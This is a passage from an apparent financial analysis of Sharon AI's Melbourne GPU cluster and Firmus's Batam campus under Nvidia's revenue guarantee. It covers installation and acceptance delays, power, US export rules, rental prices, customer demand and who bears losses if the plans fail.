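So at August prices, Sharon AI would probably lose more to Nvidia than it saved in interest. The guarantee also protects the company if it can't fill the cluster, but its main financial benefit is letting Sharon AI borrow and raise enough money to have a 40,000-GPU cluster at all.

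### Would Sharon AI have built it anyway?

Sharon AI was growing quickly before it signed with Nvidia. By mid-May it had raised its planned capacity from 70 to 100 megawatts, according to Sharon AI (2026), and had about $2.2 billion of contracts. By August it had signed contracts worth about $3.9 billion with customers other than Nvidia, covering roughly 24,000 of the 64,000 GPUs it expected to install by mid-2027. These contracts are evidence that it could win large customers without offering them anything from Nvidia's programme.

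This makes it plausible that Sharon AI would eventually have installed as many GPUs without the guarantee. It could have signed one customer, collected a deposit, borrowed against the contract and repeated the process. Manning said in August that customers wanted hundreds of thousands of GB300s from a programme that had only 40,000. If even a small part of that demand came from companies with good credit, Sharon AI could have financed their clusters separately and kept all the revenue.

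But the two contracts signed in July and August are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because the Nvidia agreement may have helped Sharon AI win them. Manning said that the programme "really put us on the map globally" and introduced the company to customers it had not known. The funding it raised in June also made it a more credible supplier. Only the ESDS and technology-company contracts, along with some small ones, were clearly signed before the Nvidia agreement, and ESDS may not be able to pay.

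Manning also expects most customers for the Nvidia cluster, including inference providers, to sign for three to five years, well beyond the one-year limit that Nishball and colleagues reported for such companies. If he is right, the guarantee may be less necessary than Nvidia suggested, although lenders could still doubt that a young company could keep paying for that long.

Without the guarantee, Sharon AI would probably have built a smaller cluster first, for customers with better credit. It might have made more money per GPU, but it would have risked missing the period when investors were eager to fund it.

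By October, lenders had indeed become more nervous about AI projects. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported that debt offered for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway carried high interest rates and a provision linked to credit ratings. Nebius, a large European neocloud, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market for riskier corporate bonds to improve, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). If companies with much longer records had to accept these terms, Sharon AI would have had trouble raising $1.6 billion that autumn.

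### Paying for Batam

Firmus's equipment would cost much more than Sharon AI's. At Nvidia's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt, equipment for 360 megawatts would cost about $9 billion. At the $62,500 per GPU used for Sharon AI, 170,000 GPUs would cost about $10.6 billion installed, not including the buildings. If a lender covered 70% of that $10.6 billion, it would provide about $7.4 billion and Firmus would have to find the other $3.2 billion.

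Firmus sold about $2.5 billion of new shares in April and August. But it also has sites to equip in Malaysia and Tasmania, and because its float failed, it didn't get the money it had planned to spend on servers in Southeast Asia.

The Blackstone-led debt facility could in principle cover the $7.4 billion for Batam, but that would leave only $2.6 billion for the other sites. The facility predates Nvidia's public offer of support, so it doesn't show how lenders value the guarantee. Neither Firmus nor its lenders have said publicly how much more Firmus will be able to borrow for Batam because of Nvidia's commitment.

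To estimate how large that commitment would need to be, suppose Firmus borrowed $7.4 billion at 9.95% over five years, with the same cover and running costs per GPU as in the Sharon AI calculation. It would need about $3.4 billion of reliable revenue a year. If Nvidia guaranteed all 170,000 GPUs, the guaranteed price would have to be about $2.29 per GPU per hour. If Nvidia guaranteed only half, the price would have to be twice as high, which is more than customers were paying for long contracts in mid-2026. Firmus would then need either signed customers for much of the site or a smaller loan.

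Firmus expects its revenue from Batam to average $4.2 billion to $5 billion a year, which would be more than enough if lenders would rely on all of it.

Lenders may also wait until Nvidia has settled every term. Cape Fear Advisors reported in December that a $3.1 billion loan to another company, ZanKore, was still held up because the terms of Nvidia's contract for unsold capacity were unfinished. Nvidia's support had already been announced. If Firmus's lenders also wait, the company will have to pay for the first Batam GPUs with its own money or with loans that do not depend on the guarantee.

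## Installing the GPUs and passing acceptance: Australia and Batam

At the end of September 2026, Sharon AI had about $1.39 billion in clusters it was still building and only $89 million of computing equipment in service, according to Sean. A cluster earns money only after acceptance, when the customer confirms that it has passed its tests. Sharon AI is taking about twice as long as its standard timetable allows to bring its cluster for the Indian cloud company ESDS to acceptance.

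### From order to first bill

On Sharon AI's August earnings call, chief executive James Manning gave an example in which a customer signs in the first month and starts paying rent in the fifth. The ESDS cluster in Sydney, which has 8,208 B300 GPUs, will reach that point in the tenth month if it keeps to its latest schedule.

| Step | Manning's example | ESDS cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Customer signs | Month 1 | April 2026 (month 1) |
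| Customer pays a deposit | Month 1 | May (month 2) |
| GPUs arrive | Within 3 to 4 months | – |
| Installation and configuration finish | 2 to 4 weeks later | By 21 November (month 8) |
| Customer accepts the cluster | – | Expected in mid-December (month 9) |
| Monthly billing starts | Month 5 | Expected in January 2027 (month 10) |

ESDS paid a deposit of $140 million, about 11% of the contract's value, using an advance from its own customers. *8,208 GPUs installed in Sydney, but ESDS bills from January* (Sean, 2026) cites a statement that ESDS filed with India's stock exchanges on 21 November. The deposit lets Sharon AI use less of its own cash to order the GPUs and networking equipment. It also reduces doubt about whether ESDS can pay, but ESDS can reclaim it if Sharon AI fails to deliver.

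An order can stall before this point if the customer can't raise the deposit, or if Sharon AI hasn't finished designing the cluster. Manning said the company has to work out a suitable design for each hall before it can offer the capacity to customers. Storage complicates the design because storage servers usually need air cooling, while GB300 racks use liquid. A customer who asks for more storage than the standard design provides may force Sharon AI to change the hall's cooling and power supply.

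The hardware may also arrive late. Manning said manufacturing limits and demand from hyperscalers were restricting the supply of GPUs, and newer cloud companies faced long waits. Sharon AI's status as an Nvidia Cloud Partner should help it get the GPUs. But it also needs network switches, cables and storage, and a shortage of any one can delay the whole cluster.

The data centre has to be ready when the GPUs arrive. If it isn't, Sharon AI has to make the final payment for machines it can't switch on. If the data centre is ready earlier, Sharon AI may have to pay rent on empty space until the GPUs come.

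Technicians connect the racks to power, cooling and the network, then install the software that lets thousands of GPUs work on one job. They also run the machines under heavy load to find weak parts. Finding a faulty cable among thousands can take much longer than replacing it, which may take minutes.

### What the customer tests

Under the ESDS contract, the last step is for Sharon AI and ESDS to test the cluster together and compare the results with the agreed requirements. Once ESDS is satisfied, they sign a commissioning certificate, and Sharon AI's obligation to provide the service begins. ESDS pays no regular service fees during the joint tests, according to Makhana Mornings' *ESDS's Sydney GPUs* (2026).

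Testing each GPU separately would not be enough, because customers often train a model on thousands of GPUs at once, and one fault can stop the whole job. Suppose each GPU, along with its cables and cooling, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a fault on any given day. A cluster of 5,000 GPUs would have about a 61% chance of getting through a day without a fault. The chance would be about 44% for ESDS's 8,208 GPUs and 2% for 40,000.

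The fault rate is an assumption, and a sensible test would allow some faults and spare machines. But the calculation helps explain why one large cluster is harder to get accepted than several small ones, and why Sharon AI is better off delivering Nvidia's cluster in phases.

ESDS has little reason to delay accepting the cluster. Its customers are due to pay it about $30 million a month, and it will pay Sharon AI $21 million, but neither payment starts until ESDS accepts the cluster. Each month of delay therefore costs ESDS about $9 million before its running costs and tax. A customer whose own product is late, by contrast, could save money by complaining about more faults to delay acceptance. Supply contracts often deal with this by treating equipment as accepted if the customer raises no valid objection before a deadline.

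ESDS said it had chosen to finish full testing before taking over the cluster, which makes sense for a customer about to commit to five years of payments. Sharon AI has also said that Nvidia's infrastructure services team must verify the cluster, with this work and the commissioning spread across December and January. If the verification runs to the end of January, Sharon AI may not collect a full month's rent.

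### Why ESDS is late

In May, Sharon AI expected revenue from ESDS to start in the third quarter of 2026, and Manning specified September, according to MarketBeat. When an analyst on the August call mentioned a start date of 16 September, Manning replied that he expected the cluster to be switched on at the end of the third quarter. He also said the data centres had looked in good order when he visited the previous week.

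ESDS and Sharon AI have since agreed on the January date. At $21 million a month, moving the start from mid-September to the beginning of January delays about $75 million of revenue. Sharon AI will probably still get the money, because the charges run for 60 months and start only after acceptance. But its GPUs will be older when the contract ends and may be harder to rent to someone else.

Sean said acceptance was holding up the cluster. This was true in late November, when ESDS had not yet taken it over, but it may not explain most of the delay. If Sharon AI finished the installation shortly before ESDS announced it on 21 November, the project was already about two months behind the September date. The cause would then be late hardware, an unfinished hall or slow installation.

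For the much larger Nvidia cluster, GPU deliveries and the completion of another company's building matter more than the tests. More technicians might shorten the testing, but Sharon AI can't speed up the deliveries or the construction.

A global technology company has accepted the first phase of its $950 million contract with Sharon AI, according to *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment*. This was probably the B300 cluster that Manning said Sharon AI had handed over in August. If so, the customer accepted its first GPUs about three months after the contract was announced, even faster than Manning's timetable.

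The first phase was small, though. In September, Sharon AI's revenue from all its customers was running at about $50 million a year. The full $950 million contract should bring in about $190 million a year, so the accepted phase can't have been much more than a quarter of the contract by value. Sharon AI delivered a small cluster quickly but has been slower with a larger one, and it has not yet installed anything close to 40,000 GPUs.

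### The third-quarter results

Sharon AI's results for the three months to September reflect these delays. The company reported revenue of $9.9 million and a net loss of $43.8 million. Revenue was about five times the second quarter's $1.9 million, which was up 412% from a year earlier, according to *Sharon AI lifts contract value to USD $8.8 billion* (Bacudo, 2026).

The net loss was about a tenth of the second quarter's loss, which had come mostly from the accounting treatment of convertible notes. But Sharon AI's revenue still did not cover the interest on its notes, and it must also pay staff and landlords while it waits for customers to accept their clusters.

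Sharon AI expects its annual revenue rate to rise from about $50 million in September to between $400 million and $450 million in January. ESDS would provide about $250 million of that, and most of the rest depends on another cluster passing its tests. If ESDS accepted its cluster a month late, the January figure would be closer to $150–200 million.

Even if both clusters pass acceptance on time, most of the capacity customers have contracted will still be unfinished. Sharon AI expects to be billing for 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts, about 23%, from January. The 72 megawatts for Nvidia make up most of the rest.

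Electricity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Sharon AI said that power was on at all 12 sites where it had contracted customers, but a site can have a power connection long before its halls have enough electrical and cooling equipment for tens of thousands of GPUs.

In August Manning said that the first material revenue would arrive in the fourth quarter, as large B300 and GB300 clusters came online. ESDS, the largest contract that was due to start in 2026, will now bring in no revenue until 2027. Fourth-quarter revenue should still exceed the third quarter's, because the technology company's first phase will be billed for the whole quarter, but Manning's forecast of a "solid Q4" looks doubtful.

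### The Nvidia cluster in Melbourne

Sharon AI plans to put Nvidia's 72 megawatts of capacity in Melbourne. Manning said in August that the design was complete and that Sharon AI had dates for when each part of the site would be ready. The company plans to install the GPUs during the first half of 2027 and bill for the whole cluster in the third quarter.

Manning did not name the site's operator on the call. NEXTDC, Sharon AI's main landlord, is the most likely candidate because it had already agreed to provide 40 megawatts at one Melbourne site by the start of 2026. It would need to add 32 megawatts to host the whole cluster there.

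A rack holds 72 GB300s, so 40,000 of them need about 556 racks. To install them in six months, Sharon AI would have to finish about 21 racks, or 1,540 GPUs, every week. At that rate it would install the equivalent of the ESDS cluster in a little over five weeks. It will probably need several crews working at once, with each phase's equipment arriving while the previous phase is still being tested.

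Sharon AI also has to order the hardware well ahead. On Manning's timetable, it needs to order between late January and mid-March for a phase due to finish at the end of June, and by about September 2026 for GPUs due to be installed at the start of 2027.

The plan leaves some time for tests. If ESDS starts paying in January, the first bill will have come about six weeks after the announcement that the GPUs were installed. If Melbourne takes as long, GPUs that Sharon AI installs at the end of June would start earning revenue in mid-August, still in the third quarter. But if the last phase runs three and a half months late, as ESDS has, Sharon AI will not be billing for the whole cluster until late November.

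Such a delay would be more expensive than the one at ESDS, because Nvidia's commitment has a fixed end date. If all the GPUs were three and a half months late, Sharon AI could permanently lose about $240 million of guaranteed revenue. It would also owe about $51 million in interest for those months on a fully drawn loan of $1.75 billion at 9.95%.

Competition for equipment and skilled workers makes a delay more likely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's 2-Gigawatt Australia Buildout Shows Sovereign AI Demand Is Real* (2026) describes plans by eight Australian data-centre operators, including NEXTDC and Firmus, to provide up to 2 gigawatts for Nvidia systems by 2027. At about 500 GPUs per megawatt, that would power about a million GPUs. Even if the operators build only part of this, they will need electricians, cooling engineers and transformers at about the same time as Sharon AI.

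Sharon AI should at least have some practice with GB300s before it starts in Melbourne, because it planned to install some for other customers in late 2026. That would help because each GB300 rack is effectively one large machine whose 72 GPUs share liquid cooling and internal connections, whereas cloud companies usually buy B300s in servers of eight.

### Who accepts Nvidia's cluster

Nvidia has reserved the capacity of the Melbourne GPUs and will presumably check each phase before its minimum payments begin. An AI company that rents 5,000 of the GPUs will probably also want to confirm that its own software runs properly.

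If Nvidia and the renter both run tests, Nvidia's acceptance would start the guaranteed payments and the renter's would start the higher rent. That would help Sharon AI, which could begin repaying its loan while the renter was still testing. If the contract instead requires a single test by the renter, Nvidia's guarantee might not help at all during a long dispute over acceptance.

Nvidia would have mixed interests in such a test. With a fixed end date, each month of delay in accepting the full cluster saves Nvidia up to $68 million in minimum payments. But it would give up its share of the rent if customers were ready to pay more than the minimum, as they were in mid-2026. It also wants other cloud companies to see the model work. It is therefore unlikely to delay on purpose while rental prices stay high. If prices fell below the guaranteed level before a phase was ready, Nvidia would have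 more reason to insist on every detail of the tests, so lenders should want the tests to have objective pass marks.

### The Batam campus

In November 2026, Firmus was still developing its Batam campus with DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company. NVIDIA expects the campus to "scale to" 360 megawatts, which suggests that Firmus will build it in stages.

The full 170,000 GPUs would make about 21 clusters the size of ESDS's. If Firmus brought one into service every month, filling the campus would take almost two years. It can shorten this by working on several halls at once, if it has the money and electricity.

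A slow start to installation would also make Firmus's revenue forecast much harder to reach. The forecast implies a price of $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour if every GPU works from the first day. If the GPUs instead come online evenly over 21 months, they would work for an average of about 85% of the six years. Firmus would then need about $3.28 to $3.93 per GPU-hour, close to what customers were paying in mid-2026.

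If Firmus made the payments due by December 2026 for the Batam GPUs, and its suppliers deliver as quickly as Sharon AI's are supposed to, the first GPUs could arrive around March or April 2027. If installation then takes a month and testing takes six weeks, the first customers might start paying in early summer. The withdrawn stock-market float makes this less certain.

Firmus plans to follow Nvidia's DSX reference design, which should save it some engineering work. But the design doesn't determine when the local grid will be ready, and DayOne's progress will matter at least as much. Firmus has relied on a partner before, in Melbourne, but at a site about a ninth of the size.

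### Why build on an island near Singapore

Singapore has fast international cables, many large companies and a long-established data-centre industry, but little spare land or electricity. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and when it started again in 2022 it kept tight control over how much capacity operators could add. In 2024 it announced plans to release at least 300 megawatts for the whole industry over the following years, compared with the 360 megawatts Firmus wants for one campus.

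Batam lies about 20 kilometres across the strait from Singapore. Its main advantages are that it has more land than Singapore and that engineers can reach it by ferry in about an hour. Light in an optical cable makes the round trip in well under a millisecond, so users in Singapore would hardly notice that the GPUs were in another country. That speed alone is a weak reason to choose Batam, because an AI model often takes far longer than a millisecond to produce the first word of its answer.

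Batam is also a free-trade zone, where companies can import equipment without paying Indonesian import duty or value-added tax. An 11% tax on $9 billion of Nvidia equipment would be about $1 billion. A company elsewhere in Indonesia might be able to reclaim some of it later, but would have to pay it all first.

Electricity is probably the harder problem. If the campus used 360 megawatts around the clock, it would consume about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year. That is what more than two million people use at Indonesia's average of roughly 1,400 kilowatt-hours each, and Batam has only about 1.3 million people. Firmus and DayOne will need either a large expansion of the island's power supply or their own generation. A lender should ask for a signed connection agreement with dates for each stage, because GPUs can't pass acceptance or earn revenue without power.

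Batam's heat and humidity also make cooling harder there than at Firmus's Tasmanian site. Liquid-cooled racks help because they can use fairly warm coolant, which needs less refrigeration. But storage and some networking equipment still need cool air, which takes more energy to produce in a tropical climate.

### US export rules

The GPUs also have to reach Indonesia legally. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, including chips that factories in Taiwan make using American technology. Rules it introduced in 2022 and widened in 2023 required exporters to get a licence to ship such chips to China and some other countries. Indonesia was not one of them, so Firmus would not have needed a licence just because the GPUs were going to Batam.

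The rules also covered buyers with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they planned to use the chips. Firmus isn't in this group, whether its headquarters are in Australia or Singapore. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator, so US officials might look more closely at who controls the site. But DayOne's origins should matter less if Firmus owns the GPUs and DayOne only provides the building.

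A customer can rent GPUs in another country without importing them. In May 2025 the US government warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI for military purposes. Firmus therefore needs to know who its customers are and what they use the GPUs for, particularly if they rent the capacity to others.

The greater risk for Firmus is that the rules change during a multi-year project. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have limited the number of advanced chips most countries could import. They would have covered Indonesia but exempted Australia and other close allies. The Trump administration dropped them that May, two days before companies had to comply.

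A similar limit in 2027 could leave Firmus with a half-full campus. Firmus would have to follow the rules in force when each shipment leaves, even if it had ordered the GPUs much earlier. Lenders could protect themselves by releasing money for each stage only once its GPUs are cleared for export. Sharon AI faces less of this risk in Australia.

### Power per GPU

The two projects allow different amounts of electricity for each GPU:

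Sharon AI: 72 megawatts ÷ 40,000 GPUs = 1.8 kilowatts per GPU

Firmus: 360 megawatts ÷ 170,000 GPUs = 2.1 kilowatts per GPU

At Sharon AI's ratio, the Batam campus would have room for 200,000 GPUs, which is 30,000 more than Firmus plans to install.

One likely reason is that the companies are counting different things. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts at full load, or 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. Sharon AI's 72 megawatts would therefore barely power the GPU racks, so the figure probably covers only the computing equipment, with the data-centre operator supplying extra electricity for cooling. Firmus's 360 megawatts might cover the whole campus.

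If that were the full explanation, the campus would use about 18% more electricity than its computing equipment. This is believable in a hot climate, but a lot more than the 3% Firmus claimed for its older immersion tanks. Either Firmus expects cooling to take much more energy in Batam, or something else explains part of the difference.

Firmus may plan to install newer GPUs in the later stages. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, uses more electricity per GPU than Blackwell Ultra, and a campus that takes several years to fill could easily contain both. Mixing them would raise the average electricity per GPU even if cooling used very little. Firmus might also have set aside more electricity for storage or kept some in reserve.

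Sharon AI's other contracts suggest that 2.1 kilowatts per GPU is not unusual. In August they covered 48 megawatts and roughly 24,000 GPUs, an average of 2.0 kilowatts each. Melbourne has the tightest allowance of the three, which could become a problem if renters ask for more storage. If storage and other equipment took 5% of the 72 megawatts away from the GPUs, and the operator couldn't supply more power, Sharon AI would have to leave out about 2,000 GPUs and would lose about $41 million a year in guaranteed revenue.

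## Finding customers for the supported GPUs

Even if nobody else rented the 40,000 GPUs in Melbourne, Nvidia's guarantee would probably be enough to repay Sharon AI's lenders. But customers have to pay more than the guaranteed price, estimated at about $2.32 per GPU-hour, for Sharon AI's shareholders to make a profit and for Nvidia to collect a revenue share.

Suppose customers would pay $4.16, the price one customer agreed to in August for B300s, and Nvidia's share of the excess is 25%. Leaving 5,000 GPUs unrented for a month would then cost Sharon AI about $5 million. It would cost Nvidia up to about $10 million in minimum payments and lost revenue share.

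### Who might rent them

In its July post, NVIDIA said the revenue-sharing model would help AI model builders, inference providers, enterprises and platforms for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Sharon AI's June release also mentioned university researchers, though few universities could afford thousands of GPUs for several years.

Nvidia named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which all sell inference, as companies that "show where compute demand is headed". It ended the post by inviting companies that needed capacity to contact Sharon AI and Firmus. It did not say that any of the three had signed with either provider, so there is no good reason to count them as customers yet.

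Nvidia also wrote that these companies' own customers need "commercial flexibility" as their products move from pilot to production. This makes long contracts risky for an inference provider. If it rents GPUs from Sharon AI for five years but its customers can leave after a month, it has to keep paying after they leave.

### How Sharon AI plans to sell the capacity

On Sharon AI's August earnings call, chief executive James Manning said he expected to rent out most of the AICP capacity on take-or-pay contracts of three to five years, with "a little bit of spot", meaning short-term rental at the market price. He expected model builders to stay longer than inference providers because model builders store more data with the cloud company.

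Manning talked about offering customers blocks of around 5,000 GPUs, so eight such customers would fill the cluster. He also wants some customers who start with 500 or 1,000 GPUs and rent more later. Having many small customers would make Sharon AI less dependent on any one of them, and it fits Nvidia's reported preference for several smaller AI firms. But filling the cluster with contracts of that size would take 40 to 80 of them.

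An analyst asked whether Sharon AI would sell the Nvidia capacity first or the 92 megawatts it had available elsewhere. Manning chose the Nvidia capacity because Sharon AI had already designed that cluster and could give customers firm delivery dates. He said some prospective customers were also asking for another 5,000 or 10,000 GPUs at Sharon AI's next site.

Sharon AI may later have a financial reason to put its best customers on GPUs outside Nvidia's programme. If Nvidia's share is 25%, renting out a covered GPU for $4.16 an hour, instead of leaving it to Nvidia, adds $1.38 an hour to Sharon AI's income. Sharon AI would keep the full $4.16 from a new GPU outside the programme. If that GPU cost $62,500, financed over five years at 10% interest, about $1.70 an hour would be left after repayments and running costs. The difference is small and depends on rough cost estimates, but it would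 grow with Nvidia's share. Nvidia therefore has good reason to watch which customers Sharon AI sends to which site.

### Choosing between term and price

Manning described each negotiation as "a bit of a balance between price and duration". Sharon AI can accept a lower price for a longer contract, which protects it if rents fall, but usually needs a higher price for a shorter one because it takes the risk of having to find another customer.

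For example, suppose one customer offers $4.50 an hour for three years and another offers $4.16 for five. The three-year contract brings in more over the five years only if Sharon AI can then rent out the GPUs for at least $3.65:

(5 × $4.16 − 3 × $4.50) ÷ 2 = $3.65

That may be difficult. A customer who starts in mid-2027 and stays for three years would leave in mid-2030, when the GB300 will be about five years old. The H100 was about four years old in March 2026, when it rented for around $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts. If GB300 rental prices fall in the same way, the next customer would pay only about 3 cents an hour more than Sharon AI's estimated guaranteed price, and Nvidia's share would be less than a cent.

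The guarantee makes this gap much less dangerous for Sharon AI than for an ordinary neocloud. If 5,000 GPUs had no customers in years four and five, Sharon AI would still receive about $2.32 an hour for each. It would earn roughly $121 million less than with a five-year customer at $4.16, again assuming a 25% share. Sharon AI can therefore accept more short contracts than a company without Nvidia's support, which is useful because many start-ups can't plan five years ahead. It could accept fewer of them if the guaranteed price fell in later years.

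Sharon AI could also offer customers an option to extend their contracts. ESDS has an option for two more years on its B300 contract, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal*. But an extension at a fixed price mostly helps the customer, who will use it only if rents have risen. If rents have fallen, Sharon AI would get the GPUs back when they were harder to rent out.

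Manning argued that customers tend to renew because moving means rebuilding and retesting their software and waiting months for another company's hardware. He also said that Sharon AI's access to newer GPUs would encourage them to stay. But a customer who stays with Sharon AI and moves to newer machines at another site would still leave the covered GB300s in Melbourne unused.

### No clear sign of a resale contract

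In August, Manning said talks with several customers for the AICP cluster were "very materially advanced" and that investors should expect announcements. Sharon AI does not appear to have announced a contract for any of the 40,000 GPUs by late November 2026. It could have signed one without announcing it, but the published totals suggest its new business came from outside the AICP cluster.

Sean reported that Sharon AI's contracted capacity rose from 120 megawatts in August to 129 in November, while total contract value rose from about $8.8 billion to $9.6 billion. Renting out GPUs that Nvidia has reserved shouldn't increase contracted capacity, which already includes Nvidia's 72 megawatts. If the extra $0.8 billion pays for the extra 9 megawatts over five years, the price is about $18 million per megawatt a year, close to what Sharon AI charged in August for capacity outside the programme.

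The $373 million contract that Sharon AI announced in August is for additional GPUs and is not a resale, although Manning pointed to it when an analyst asked about AICP prices. Mitchell (2026), in *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia*, reported that the contract raised Sharon AI's planned number of GPUs from 62,000 to 64,000, which a contract for some of the existing 40,000 would not have done. The customer is also renting B300s, while the Nvidia cluster will use GB300s.

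The lack of an announcement has several possible explanations. Sharon AI doesn't have to accept the first offer, since Nvidia will pay for unrented GPUs once they are running. Customers may want to see the ESDS cluster pass its tests before they commit to a larger one. The reported pause in some of Nvidia's deals could also have delayed negotiations, if it affected Sharon AI. If Sharon AI still has no customers when the first phase is ready in 2027, weak demand will be a more likely explanation.

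### What a resale adds to total contract value

If a start-up rents 5,000 of the Melbourne GPUs, its contract and Nvidia's will both cover the same machines. Sharon AI's definition of total contract value does not specify how to avoid double counting.

At $4.16 an hour for five years, the start-up would pay about $911 million. Nvidia's minimum for the same GPUs over those five years is about $508 million and already forms part of the total. The increase therefore depends on the method:

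| Method | Increase in total contract value |
|---|---|
| Add the start-up's whole contract | $911 million |
| Replace Nvidia's minimum with the start-up's payments | $403 million |
| Replace Nvidia's minimum and deduct a 25% share for Nvidia | $302 million |

Replacing Nvidia's minimum with the value of customer contracts gives the best measure of what customers will spend. Also deducting Nvidia's share gives the amount that Sharon AI would gain. Manning called resale "recontracting", which suggests that customer contracts would replace the minimum, but he did not explain how the company would calculate the total.

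When Sharon AI announces a contract, investors can check whether it has counted the same GPUs twice. It probably has if total contract value rises by the new contract's full amount while contracted megawatts stay the same.

### Customers at Batam

Firmus does not appear to have named a customer for Batam either. OpenAI and Meta have contracts for other sites, and the committed agreements behind the Batam revenue forecast may be with Nvidia.

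Firmus also has far more capacity to fill than Sharon AI. It would need 34 customers renting 5,000 GPUs each to use all 170,000 at Batam, while Sharon AI would need eight. A company the size of OpenAI could rent much of the campus, but that would do little to help the smaller AI companies for which Nvidia designed the model. If Nvidia insists on many tenants, Firmus will need a much larger sales effort than it has needed so far.

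### How strong demand is

Manning said that customers had asked for "hundreds of thousands of GB300s" under AICP. These requests are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence of demand than signed contracts. A start-up that needs 5,000 GPUs might ask four cloud companies, which would together report demand for 20,000. When GPUs are scarce, the start-up also has a reason to ask for more than it needs, in case it gets only part of its request.

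Other sellers make similar statements. IREN, a larger neocloud, called demand stronger than ever in November, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). It also reported a $20 billion backlog of contracted revenue, about two-thirds of it from investment-grade customers. Weaker borrowers account for the other third, roughly $6.7 billion, so they sign large contracts too.

Cohere, a model builder in the group that Nvidia wants to reach, signed a five-year agreement worth $525.6 million for dedicated GPUs from a small cloud company (Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*). The deal supports Manning's claim that AI natives will commit for years. It is weaker evidence about inference providers, which Nishball and colleagues said refused to sign for more than one year. Cohere is now a less likely customer for Melbourne, because it has already found GPUs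 elsewhere.

Contract prices give a better idea of demand than sellers' descriptions, because customers have agreed to pay them. These are the most useful figures for Blackwell GPUs in 2026:

| When | GPU and contract | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| April | B300, five years, ESDS | About $3.48 |
| July | GB300, six years, Nishball and colleagues' estimate | About $4.00 |
| August | B300, five years, global AI platform | About $4.16 |
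| August | B200, length of contract not given, published by Nvidia | $5.30 to $7.05 |
| August to November | Sharon AI's new contracts, estimated | About $4 |

Sharon AI's price for B300s rose by about a fifth between April and August. Storage probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since ESDS's contract also included 17.8 petabytes.

The figure for August to November is a rough estimate. It assumes that the extra contracts, worth $0.8 billion, last five years and that each of the 9 new megawatts powers 500 GPUs. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about $3.50 to $4.60. The Cohere contract works out at exactly $12,000 an hour, which is consistent with 3,000 GPUs at $4 each. But it is also consistent with 4,000 GPUs at $3, and the GPUs may not be Blackwells.

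This evidence suggests that rents stayed well above Sharon AI's guaranteed price through the autumn. But it comes mostly from sellers and covers only a few contracts. A lender should ask for the prices in several recently signed GB300 contracts, especially ones with young AI companies.

### Competition from Vera Rubin

Soon after Sharon AI installs the GB300s, Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs could make them harder to rent out. Manning expected to install Vera Rubin systems elsewhere in late 2027 or early 2028, within months of the Melbourne cluster's planned completion. He had not priced the systems in August, but customers interested in AICP were already asking for them.

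A customer choosing between a GB300 and a Vera Rubin GPU will compare the cost of doing the same amount of work on each. Assume a Vera Rubin GPU does three times as much work as a GB300 and rents for $9 an hour. A customer who could get either would pay no more than $3 an hour for the GB300. At that price, Nvidia's 25% share of the excess would be $0.17 an hour, down from $0.46 at the August price. A customer who couldn't get the new GPUs might pay much more for the old ones.

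Sharon AI therefore has a good reason to sign five-year customers before Vera Rubin is widely available, even at a slightly lower price. Well-informed customers may instead want a shorter contract, a discount for the later years or the right to move to newer GPUs. Sharon AI will find it easier to refuse these terms if GPUs are still scarce in early 2027.

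## Working out who bears the loss if the plan fails

Nvidia's guarantee protects Sharon AI's lenders well if too few customers want the GPUs, but poorly if Sharon AI installs the GPUs late or can't keep them running, because Nvidia pays only for working capacity.

Earlier estimates give a rough idea of the sums at risk. Suppose the Melbourne cluster costs $2.5 billion, and Sharon AI borrows $1.75 billion of that over five years at 9.95% and puts in the other $750 million itself. If nobody else rents the GPUs, Nvidia pays about $813 million a year. After $203 million in running costs and $461 million in loan payments, Sharon AI keeps $149 million a year until it repays the loan.

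| What goes wrong | Nvidia | Sharon AI | Its lenders | Its shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents fall below the guaranteed price | Pays up to $813 million a year | Can still pay its bills | Get their money back | Make a modest profit or none |
| All the GPUs are a year late | Pays nothing for that year | Loses $813 million of guaranteed revenue | Probably get their money back, but later | Lose about a third of their $750 million |
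| Nvidia terminates after two years | Stops paying | Needs customers for every GPU | Depend on market rents for the last $1.15 billion | Could lose everything |
| Sharon AI becomes insolvent | May be able to leave | Loses control of the cluster | Take the GPUs, perhaps without the guarantee | Probably lose everything |

### Rental prices fall below the guaranteed price

Suppose the market price for renting a GB300 falls to $1.50 an hour. Sharon AI can still rent its unrented GPUs to Nvidia for about $2.32 an hour each, so it can keep paying its lenders. Nvidia overpays by 82 cents per GPU per hour, or about $287 million a year for the whole cluster, even if it finds a use for every GPU. If it has no use for them, it loses the full $813 million it pays each year.

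Sharon AI's shareholders would miss out on most of the profit they hoped for. Over six years, the guarantee alone would return about $1.36 billion on their $750 million. If the cluster turned out to cost $2.9 billion, they would roughly break even.

Customers who had already signed at $4.16 would still owe that price, but they would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and some start-ups would fail. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) wrote that cloud companies can "unilaterally" take capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to other customers at a higher price. Nvidia's commitment decreases as those customers use the capacity. The wording does not make clear whether the commitment increases again when a customer leaves.

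If a start-up rents 5,000 GPUs from Sharon AI and fails after two years, Sharon AI could receive up to $406 million over the remaining four years if Nvidia's commitment resumes. Kress's description of the commitment as a minimum revenue guarantee suggests that it does, but a lender should want to see that in the contract.

### The GPUs are late

If the whole cluster were a year late, Sharon AI could lose $813 million of guaranteed revenue because the agreement's end date is fixed. It would also owe about $174 million in extra interest.

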